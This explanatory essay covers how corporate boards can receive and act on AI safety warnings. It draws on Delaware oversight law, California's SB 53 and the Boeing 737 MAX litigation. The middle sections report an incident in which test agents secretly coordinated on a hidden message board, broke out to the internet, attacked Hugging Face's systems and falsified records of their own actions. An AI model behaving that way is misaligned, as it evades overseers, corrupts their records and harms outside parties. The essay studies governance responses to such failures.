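# What corporate boards should decide about AI safety warnings and AI agents

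## What a board does, and where AI enters its work

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, oversees how that person runs the company and can dismiss them. The directors are accountable for the company as a whole. Shareholders elect the directors but do not run the business. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains in its principles of corporate governance that shareholders differ in their aims and abilities, and that a company has to make decisions quickly. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other officers, runs the company day to day. Some countries formally separate the two roles, with a supervisory board above a management board of executives.

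AI enters a board's work in two ways. Someone may warn that an AI system the company has built or bought is unsafe, or management may want to let AI systems act on the company's behalf. In both cases, someone has to determine whether the board should make the decision, and directors without technical training cannot check the evidence themselves.

### The board and management

Accounts of directors' duties often start with the law of Delaware, the US state that *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes as a leading jurisdiction of incorporation. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company or directs the people who do. Boards of large companies direct others but keep a few decisions for themselves. The main ones, according to *The Delaware Way*, an official state summary of the law,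 are long-term plans and strategy, and the hiring and firing of executives.

British practice is similar. Under the UK Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), the chief executive proposes a strategy and then delivers whatever the board agrees. The FRC also recommends a formal schedule of matters that only the board may decide. Managers may prepare and argue for these reserved decisions, but they may not take them alone. The OECD adds that boards should settle the company's risk appetite, meaning the types and amount of risk it will accept.

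Company law largely leaves each board to draw up its own schedule, except for some major transactions, and the FRC's guidance is not binding. Whether an AI matter reaches the directors therefore depends a good deal on what they put in the schedule, and otherwise on what managers think is worth raising.

### Delegation and committees

A board can delegate decisions to officers and to committees of its own members. For companies incorporated since July 1996, the Delaware Code bars committees only from changing the bylaws and from acting on matters (other than electing or removing directors) that the statute requires shareholders to vote on. Releasing an AI model falls into neither category, so a Delaware board could apparently let a committee make the final decision on a release, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

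The OECD and the FRC are more cautious and treat committees as support for the full board, which stays responsible for the important decisions. If a committee and the board cannot settle a disagreement, the FRC says the committee should have the right to report it to shareholders.

Listed companies normally have committees for audit, pay and nominations, and some add one for risk. Boards have not settled on which committee should oversee AI. *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, assigns strategy to the full board, AI risk and model governance to the audit committee, effects on the workforce to the pay committee, and the directors' own skills to the nominating committee. Only 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 15% in 2021. PwC's division of work suits a slow change across a whole business better than an urgent warning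 about a single system, because the warning may involve several committees without clearly being the responsibility of any one of them.

Only directors sit on board committees, and a Delaware director must be a natural person, so an AI system cannot hold a seat. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) suggests an "ethical review board" to vet AI projects. This group may be useful, but despite its name it would be part of management, since its members would be staff from legal, compliance and technical teams.

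### Why directors know what managers tell them

Bafus and colleagues, who write for the law firm Fenwick & West, observe that directors depend "almost entirely on management" for the information they use to judge a company. Managers work there every day and run the systems that produce the reports. An independent director, meaning one who is not an employee of the company and has no material tie to its managers, mostly sees the papers for the next meeting. The FRC makes the chief executive responsible for ensuring that those papers are accurate and timely, and for explaining fairly any disagreement among senior managers before the board decides. So the person whose performance the board is judging also controls much of the evidence. Even when everyone is honest, an engineer's doubt about a test can weaken as it passes through a team leader, a head of research and a chief executive.

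*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors, uses the term "circular governance" for the extreme case, in which managers set the terms of their own oversight. In the association's 2025 survey of public-company boards, which had 211 responses, more than 62% of directors said their board set aside time to discuss AI, but only 21% reported an audit of where the company was using it. Many boards were therefore discussing AI in 2025 without having checked where their company used it, although managers at those companies may well keep a list, and the numbers may have risen since.

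Directors must rely on others, and the Delaware Code protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The State of Delaware adds that directors should read such material critically. To give outside directors a second source of information, the OECD recommends access to the internal auditor and the head of risk, and independent advice at the company's expense.

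### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, but only of what matters to the decision. Delaware courts generally find a breach only when directors were grossly negligent, meaning that they departed drastically from what a careful director would do. A company's charter may free directors from paying damages for such a breach.

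The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and to put the company's interests above their own. They may not have the company break the law for profit, and no charter can shield them from liability for disloyalty. Loyalty also includes the duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to watch for the company's central risks and respond to what they learn.

Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to informed decisions that directors make in good faith. A Delaware court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board took due care. According to the State of Delaware, the rule exists because shareholders would not want directors to avoid sensible risks for fear of a lawsuit. Bafus and colleagues expect the rule to protect most decisions about AI strategy, but they warn that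 a board that ignored AI altogether might count as uninformed.

The OECD would extend this protection to decisions with clear short-term costs, as long as those responsible diligently assessed whether the company could expect to benefit in the long run. A board that delays a profitable AI product after studying the evidence of danger has a good claim to the same deference as one that studies the evidence and launches.

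### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or software, often in many steps without anyone approving each one. PwC says people usually give the system an objective, and it works through the task, using databases or other programs and adjusting to the results until it has finished.

Suppose a customer writes to a shop about a kettle that arrived broken. A chatbot that only answers questions can explain the refund policy, but an agent can find the order, check it against the policy, refund the customer and close the complaint before any employee has seen it.

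When software only answers questions, a person can usually ignore a bad reply before it does any harm. When an agent makes a mistake, the money may be gone before anyone notices, and the agent may repeat the mistake in every similar complaint. The shop has in effect given the agent some of the authority it would otherwise give a clerk. Boards delegate authority through managers to staff, and now some of it passes to software as well. Somebody has to decide which accounts the agent can open, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask.

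It is hard to tell how far companies have gone in adopting AI agents. *What agentic AI is and does*, an OECD article, cites a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which nearly half of respondents used agents or planned to. That figure combines people who use agents with people who only plan to, and programmers' use of agents is a poor guide to their use in shops.

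### Companies that build AI and companies that use it

A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's law on these companies defines them by the computing power used in training. It also has a category of "large" frontier developers, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. A deploying company uses AI systems in its own business, whether or not it built them. Most companies that use AI are deploying companies, including the shop with the refund agent. According to Sandlin and colleagues, the most common uses (customer support, writing software and marketing) rely mainly on products from outside suppliers.

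The hard decision for a frontier developer's board is whether a new model is safe enough to use or release, and the company's own researchers have the test results. The board of a company that deploys a purchased system is more likely to ask what the system should be allowed to do, and what happens if the supplier's assurances prove wrong. This board usually cannot examine the model. Sandlin and colleagues warn that ordinary purchasing procedures may accept a supplier's claims about accuracy without securing a way to audit them.

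MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* notes that a US state law on AI "developers" may cover a handful of frontier companies or nearly any business that meaningfully modifies an AI system, depending on the drafting. Under the broader definition, a retailer that adapts a model it bought could have a developer's obligations.

The word "deploy" can also be confusing. In business it usually means putting a system to use. In the California statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, it means making a frontier model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. The New York definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* is almost identical.

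Internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without release to customers, therefore falls outside the statutory term. A frontier developer might have a new model write code or run experiments for its staff while no customer can reach it. California regulates this in part. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, says a developer's published safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, large developers must also send a state office summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. But a developer has to publish its report on a new model only when it makes the model available to a third party. While a model stays inside the company, no customers can complain about it and there is no published report on it to read, so the board is one of the few bodies outside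 management in a position to ask questions.

### Three things a board can do

Overseeing AI can mean any of three things for a board. The board can set a policy, which is a rule made in advance for a whole class of cases. It can approve or reject one proposed action. Or it can check managers' work by getting evidence that they did what they said they would. The examples below are invented.

| Act | A shop with a refund agent | A frontier developer |
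|---|---|---|
| Setting a policy | No agent may refund more than £100 unless an employee agrees | Nobody may release a model before staff complete a stated set of safety tests |
| Approving an action | The board agrees to give the agent access to all customer accounts | The board agrees to release one particular model |
| Checking | Internal auditors sample last quarter's refunds for payments over £100 | An outside evaluator confirms that staff completed the tests before release |

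A board that has adopted a policy may feel that it has approved every system the policy covers, even though it has reviewed none of them. It may mistake a presentation by managers for an independent check when nobody else has tested what they report. The FRC also lists a tendency to bring matters to the board for sign-off rather than debate as one cause of poor decisions.

The acts also differ in the time and people they require. One policy can govern thousands of refunds, but each approval takes up part of a meeting, so a board has time to approve only rare and important matters. Checking takes less of the directors' time but requires someone who does not work for the managers under review.

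### The two questions

There is a case for the board deciding only a few matters itself when a safety warning arrives or managers want to use AI agents. Directors meet seldom and know less than managers do, and Bafus and colleagues worry that directors with better data of their own will start second-guessing operational decisions. The OECD, however, sees a particular role for independent directors where the interests of managers, the company and its shareholders may diverge. Its examples include executive pay and takeovers, but an AI launch on which a chief executive's bonus depends would also fit.

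The other question is how a board can judge what it cannot technically verify. In PwC's 2026 survey, 71% of directors named AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening. PwC does not expect directors to become AI experts, and waiting for that expertise would delay the board's decisions.

Both questions became pressing in 2026. OpenAI reported in August that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord to police themselves. Ordinary companies were meanwhile moving agents into routine work, and in August PwC advised their boards to prepare for a workforce of people and AI agents.

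## What counts as a safety warning, and how it reaches the board

A safety warning is information suggesting that an AI system may cause serious harm or that a safeguard is failing. It can come from a person, a test, an incident or an outside body. Most warnings begin several levels below the board, and most do not need a director's attention. Escalation means passing a matter up to someone with more authority, either because a rule requires it or because someone judges it necessary. If escalation fails, directors may never learn of a warning that needed their decision.

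### Kinds of warning and how far to trust them

A failed test is good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, but a pass is weaker evidence that it can't. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records of about 1,300 agent runs from the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some small falsification. The test was also partly faulty, because its designers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of those tasks. A director who hears that a model passed or failed should ask what the test could detect.

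A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will take extra precautions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. A model can cross a threshold before anyone has seen it cause harm. The warning should be taken seriously because the company chose the threshold before it knew which product would cross it. But managers usually choose the threshold and measure models against it, and they can later propose changing it. A board that wants to hear about crossings should therefore also hear about those proposals.

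Incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) are harder to dismiss as hypothetical, though people can still misread what happened. METR wants AI companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. With a shared log, someone can notice that three small incidents in different teams have the same cause.

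Employees who dissent are often closest to the evidence, but they may see only part of it, and some have a grievance or want to win an internal argument. The documents they provide deserve more weight than their seniority. A warning is also more credible when it goes against its author's interests, as when a product manager asks to delay her own launch.

Outside researchers do not depend on the company for their careers, but they see only part of the system and may misjudge the rest, and some want publicity or a reward. A government's notice can lead to legal consequences, so the board should know about it even if managers think the government is mistaken. If a company deploys purchased software, the most important outside notice may come from the supplier.

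Directors should consider how far they trust a warning separately from how quickly they need to hear it. An anonymous note alleging that a model can help someone build a weapon may well be false, but somebody still has to look into it at once. If the company waits for proof before telling the board, the harm could happen first.

### The Hugging Face incident as a history of information

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026 that lets readers trace who at the company had which signal.

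| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in OpenAI's research systems left one another messages on an improvised board and reached the internet against the rules | An internal team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board | Incident responders and on-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
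| July 4–6 | A software service failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Incident responders, and the software's developer, which heard of the flaw on July 6 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data | The public |
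| July 19–20 | A new internal alert led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were involved | OpenAI's responders, then Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |

So staff had noticed signals three times before the break-in. After the outage in early July, they fixed the faults they had found, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that time that the message board existed, or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen activity on the message board in late May, and responders had identified it on June 27. Some staff had known about it for more than five weeks, but the information had not reached those leaders, who rank well below the board of directors.

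On July 20, OpenAI's responders found passwords and similar credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had left behind. They asked Hugging Face to replace them, but it had already replaced two after it was broken into. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company had gone about a week without knowing this.

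OpenAI's account also changed. In early August, its researchers told a security conference that the message board had grown for roughly two months without staff noticing, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Admits Its Own AI Agents Secretly Built a Hidden Message Board*. Three weeks later, the technical report mentioned the team that had noticed in late May. Metz and Stone led with that admission in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The first account may have been incomplete because the investigation was still under way. But directors who relied on it would have believed there had been no early warning. A board in this position should ask for a written chronology, and for a correction whenever the chronology changes.

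The record contains almost nothing about the board itself. OpenAI writes that teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the response was under way, but it does not say when the chief executive first heard of the incident. It says that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides independent board-level oversight, and that the investigation and repairs went through its established review processes. It does not say when any director learned of the incident, what the committee asked, or whether the signals of May and June reached the committee. Directors may still have been informed, because a technical report could leave these details out.

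METR's investigation does not fill this gap. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. But OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between July 7 and July 13, and left out earlier events in training and OpenAI's own investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an account of how the information moved between its people.

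OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But such signals are easy to pick out afterward, and OpenAI has not published how many of the similar alerts its staff handled in May and June came to nothing. Without that number, it is hard to judge how unreasonable the June 27 decision was.

### How warnings get lost on the way up

The people who handled the June alert had to decide whether to stop a test, but not whether to tell anyone senior. A warning can get no further than that even when everyone involved is competent. OpenAI also says the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety incident and security incident. When nobody is responsible for a warning as a whole, each team can deal with its own part, as the responders did when they repaired the software.

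Deadlines are another cause. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say no new precautions followed. The Times saw the emails, but the employees are anonymous. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. The article does not mention any director seeing the emails, so the warning seems to have stopped with the executives, who were also responsible for the release date.

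Companies can also mishandle warnings from outsiders. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the Objective-See Foundation, told the New York Times that his team's report of a flaw stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme until he contacted friends at the company. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron said OpenAI first objected to how they had found a flaw. OpenAI's security chief called their efforts "pretty sad", but he later apologised and the company paid them.

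A small calculation with invented figures shows how quickly such losses add up. Suppose that a serious warning has to pass through four levels of management, and that each level passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the board is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The board would miss 59 of every 100 serious warnings even though each manager passes on four out of five. If staff also had a direct channel to an independent director, and it worked only half the time, the board would miss a warning only when both routes failed. The probability of that is 0.59 × 0.5 ≈ 0.30, so about 70% of warnings would arrive. Without the direct channel, training every manager to pass on nine warnings in ten would get only 66% to the board.

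These results assume that levels and routes fail independently, which is unlikely to be quite true. Managers at different levels see the same evidence, so a warning that convinces one will often convince the next. In the extreme case where all four always act alike, 80% of warnings get through the chain. The assumption probably overstates how much the direct channel adds, because employees who say nothing to their managers for fear of losing their jobs may not trust a hotline either. If the two routes fail together as often as these figures allow, the board hears only 50% of warnings, and the channel adds 9 percentage points instead of 29. A direct channel helps most when the people who run it do not work for the managers whom employees fear.

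The calculation doesn't account for warnings that are weakened on the way to the board, or for false alarms, which a direct channel also carries. A board can estimate its own figure by having someone take twenty warnings from the company's incident log and check how many appeared in the board's papers and how they were worded.

### What must reach the board

A written rule reduces the number of people who have to use their judgment. Six features of a warning seem relevant:

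- **Severity:** the system could contribute to deaths, serious injuries or losses that endanger the company.
- **Irreversibility:** nobody could undo the harm, as when private data leaks or a developer releases a model for anyone to download.
- **Harm to outsiders:** customers, other companies or the public would suffer it.
- **A failed safeguard:** a control that the company relied on did not work, even if nothing bad followed.
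- **Disagreement among experts:** qualified people who have seen the evidence disagree about whether the system is safe, and managers want to go ahead.
- **A complaint about senior managers:** someone alleges that an executive hid, altered or ignored safety evidence.

A board could decide to receive any warning that involves severe or irreversible harm or a complaint about senior managers, and any warning that meets at least two of the other criteria. This is a proposal rather than an established standard, and borderline cases show where it needs work.

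If the shop's agent, which may refund no more than £100, pays out £140 on ten occasions, a safeguard has failed. But the shop bears the loss and can afford it, so the matter stays with managers. If the agent also emails one customer's address to another, it has harmed outsiders too, and under the rule the matter goes to the board. Involving the board seems absurd for a single leaked address, though it would seem right for 10,000.

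Wardle's report raises the same difficulty. On a device that an attacker had already compromised, the flaw would have exposed a ChatGPT user's entire private chat history. Nobody can take back a leaked conversation, so irreversibility alone would send the report to the board, and a large software company may receive many reports like it. The rule should therefore count irreversibility or harm to outsiders only when many people could be affected or the harm to any one of them would be grave, and the board should set a number for "many".

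Suppose one researcher objects to a release and twenty of her colleagues do not. Managers can settle the matter if she thinks the model gives poor tax advice. But if she thinks it could help someone make a biological weapon, her warning should go to the board because the harm could be so severe, even though most of her colleagues disagree. The board paper should also include her colleagues' response, so that directors see both sides.

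The proposed rule is harder to apply to the signals at OpenAI. In late May, agents had reached the internet against the rules, so a safeguard had failed, and agents with internet access could seriously harm outsiders. Under the rule, that goes to the board. The alert of June 27 concerned activity inside the company's own research systems, so by itself it might count only as a failed safeguard. Someone would have had to connect it with what the other team saw in May, which again depends on a shared log. The rule might also have sent the board many harmless cases from the same weeks. A board can start with a broad rule and narrow it after a few months if most reports are trivial. Starting with a narrow rule is riskier because directors cannot see which warnings it excludes.

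The last case is an anonymous complaint, so far without evidence, that a vice-president told staff to repeat a safety test until the model passed. The complaint should go straight to an independent director, because the normal route may run through the vice-president or their friends.

The managers who would have to delay their own launch should not be the only ones who decide whether the criteria apply. The head of safety and the internal auditor should each be able to send a warning to the board without anyone's consent, and the person who first raised it should be able to attach a statement in their own words. The rule also needs a deadline, and directors should hear of an incident at least as soon as the state does. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate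 authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

OpenAI is now writing its own escalation rules. They will set severity levels for behaviour such as attempts to get round restrictions, unauthorised coordination between agents and evasion of other companies' security controls. They will also clarify who may pause or stop an activity. OpenAI's published outline does not specify a severity level at which the board must be told.

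### The reporting channel in California's SB 53

SB 53 gives some warnings a route that does not depend on managers passing them on. It requires large frontier developers to have an internal process through which covered employees, as the statute defines them, can report anonymously. These employees may use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

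Under the statute's wording, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's overview, describes what directors receive as "summaries", but the statute refers to the disclosures and responses themselves. A board would do well to insist on the originals, because summarizing is another step that can weaken a warning.

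If an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share the report does not extend to that person. But their colleagues still receive it, and some of them may work for the accused. If the complaint is about the chief executive, all the other officers on the list do. A board can prevent this by having such complaints go only to independent directors.

The channel covers much less than a board needs to know. The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. An employee who fears a smaller disaster has no right under the act to use the channel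 unless the company has also broken the act. Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have been a reportable "critical safety incident". Most branches of the definition require death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. One branch covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its monitoring. That may fit the falsified records that Wijk and colleagues found, but only if the behaviour also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

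Quarterly sharing is also slow. An employee's report that just misses one quarterly package may wait about three months for the next, and the agents broke into Hugging Face less than seven weeks after the signals of late May. The quarterly package can help a board see patterns, but urgent warnings need the faster rule that the board writes for itself.

Smaller frontier developers do not have to provide the channel, but the act still bars them from retaliating against covered employees who make protected reports. The act does not apply to deploying companies, but they can copy the monthly update, which takes little effort and lets an employee notice when nobody is dealing with a warning.

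### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

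On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because, they said, these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board, while the Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own safety leaders and makes recommendations to management. The letter asks OpenAI to keep its public promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing, partly by reading the models' written reasoning, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

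OpenAI replied the next day in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express quotes in full. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed that the industry should commit to keeping models open to monitoring.

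Both sides thus endorse much the same policies but disagree about why the three lost their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion article by three critics of OpenAI, quotes Balesni as saying the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers deny leaking information to the press. They also say that rumours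 about a board-level memo are circulating and that nobody at OpenAI raised the matter with them.

OpenAI has published no evidence for its account, and the researchers' version rests mainly on their own word. The blog thezvi, which is sceptical of the company, reports that most outside commentators believe the researchers, but accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for saying little. Outsiders cannot tell from public information which account is correct.

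Even if Korbak is right about the reason, SB 53 may not have protected his conversations with METR. According to the official digest, the act protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. That list does not include private evaluators such as METR.

### What a board could do without taking sides

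The board can act on the safety concerns straight away, without waiting to find out whether the three broke company rules. Whether the concerns are sound doesn't depend on how the three behaved or how they were treated. The board could ask for a list of every safety matter they were working on, with the name of the person now responsible for each and the date of the next step.

To review the dismissals, independent directors could hire a lawyer who has not advised management on the case and who reports only to them. The lawyer would need the investigation file and would have to check which policy each person allegedly broke, whether it was in writing at the time, whether OpenAI had treated others who did the same thing the same way, and whether the researchers had criticized anyone who made the decision. The date of the policy matters because Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still developing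 its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. The three should be able to answer every allegation, including any about the memo. Management should keep all related messages until the review ends.

Some directors may have to recuse themselves. The letter says Balesni discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives, and understood them to be supportive. If he did, those directors are possible witnesses and should not also judge the case.

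The board could also ask METR directly whether its access has changed since the dismissals, and have management tell staff in writing what they may discuss with which outside evaluators and who can approve exceptions. The board can do both without deciding whose account is correct. Clear rules would help prevent another breach if OpenAI is right, and would spare colleagues from guessing what could get them fired if the researchers are right.

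For future cases, a company could require managers to notify an independent director before they dismiss anyone who has raised a serious safety warning in the past year. The director would see the warning and the stated reason for the dismissal before the employee left, but could not veto the decision. Critics could object that employees who expect to lose their jobs might raise warnings to protect themselves, and that directors would end up running personnel matters. Leaving the final decision with managers addresses most of these concerns.

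## The legal duty to watch for warnings and respond

Directors can breach Delaware's duty of oversight in two ways, by never trying to set up a way for serious warnings to reach the board or by knowingly doing nothing about a warning they hear. Lawyers call a lawsuit over either breach a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Shareholders seldom win these lawsuits. The closest precedent for a board facing an AI safety warning is the case Boeing's shareholders brought after two of its aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

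### The cases behind the duty

The judge in *Caremark* thought that a claim of failing to monitor a company was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach and placed oversight under the duty of loyalty. Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, explains that a director who breaches the duty of oversight may be personally liable because no charter can excuse disloyalty.

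*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying reports about food safety, but the board had no committee for the subject, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' case go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream company, so the directors could not leave managers to decide what to tell them.

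A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to officers within their own areas of responsibility. At an AI developer, a head of security who knowingly withheld evidence of a dangerous failure might therefore breach the duty even if the directors never heard about it. Matera notes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that lawyers still debate this extension.

### Why bad faith is hard to prove

For a *Caremark* claim, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were failing to do their job, and there is rarely written evidence of that. Carelessness, such as reading a safety report too quickly and missing the alarming page, is not enough. Neither is gross negligence, which may include approving a dangerous product after a ten-minute discussion with no written materials.

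When poor oversight costs a company money, the right to sue belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to use it. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board must show that the directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because most of them face a substantial likelihood of liability. Shareholders must show this with specific facts at the start of the case, before they can question any witness.

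They get many of those facts from company records, which Delaware law lets shareholders inspect for a proper purpose. Boeing's shareholders received more than 44,100 documents. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, reasoned that the court could infer the directors had not done something if nothing in those documents showed them doing it. A board that discusses a safety warning but keeps no minutes may therefore struggle to prove the discussion took place.

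### What Boeing's board lacked

Zurn, the judge, was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true. The allegations never went to trial, but the company's own documents support many of them.

Both aircraft were 737 MAX planes, whose larger engines tended to tilt the nose upward in flight. Boeing added software to push the nose back down. The software relied on a single sensor that often failed, so a false reading could send a plane into a dive. Boeing found that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed pilots would respond within four.

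The board knew none of this. According to three people at the 2011 meeting where it approved the aircraft, no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. The chief executive's monthly reports covered sales and production. Boeing's internal Safety Review Board consisted of middle managers and had no link to the directors.

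Employees' warnings also failed to reach the board, though some reached senior executives. In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the factory wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. When he later said that he had seen the military shut down operations over lesser safety problems, the programme head replied that the military did not have to make a profit.

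### Between the two crashes

| Date | What happened | What the board heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people | Managers told the board nothing for a week |
| Early November | The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the software would cause a fatal crash every two to three years | Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, emailed directors that Boeing believed the fleet was safe, and did not mention the software |
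| November 12–13 | *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software | Muilenburg told directors that the report was false |
| November 23 | Boeing was already revising the software | Managers held an optional call for directors, of which there are no minutes |
| December 16–17 | The board held its regular meeting | Directors set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters |
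| February 25, 2019 | The US Justice Department had by now opened a criminal investigation | The board put off any investigation of its own, at least until regulators had finished |
| March 10 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people | Muilenburg wrote to the board the next day about maintaining confidence in the aircraft |
| March 13 | The FAA grounded the aircraft | The board discussed grounding it only after the FAA had acted |

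Muilenburg sent the directors a good deal of information in these months, but he chose what to send, and almost all of it was reassuring. Newspapers were reporting that the software was dangerous, but the directors do not seem to have asked anyone outside management which account was right. In April 2019, after the second crash, the board set up a committee on aircraft safety and heard for the first time from the executives in charge of engineering and safety at Boeing's largest division.

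### What the court decided

Zurn held that the shareholders had a case on both grounds. The board had made no real attempt to set up a reporting system for aircraft safety, and it had then ignored an obvious red flag, the Lion Air crash.

Boeing's directors argued that they had tracked the FAA's long review of the aircraft and that presentations to the board had named safety as a company value. Zurn answered that the board had tracked the review to find out when Boeing could sell the plane, and that satisfying a regulator does not show that a board has its own reporting system. The same reasoning applies to AI developers that publish every document a statute requires but send their directors nothing about safety.

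Zurn based her finding on bad faith partly on the directors' own words. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins proposed in an email that the board spend a whole meeting on quality. He recalled that board meetings at another company where he had been a director began with product safety. David Calhoun, then the lead director, told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Both statements were false. Zurn concluded that the directors knew what they should have been doing. Collins's email is weaker evidence of this than Calhoun's interviews, because Collins may have seen the problem only after the second crash, but the court had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour.

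The judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to judge those claims fairly. She also dismissed a claim over the roughly $38.6 million in share awards that Muilenburg kept when he left, because the directors might reasonably have wanted to avoid a public fight.

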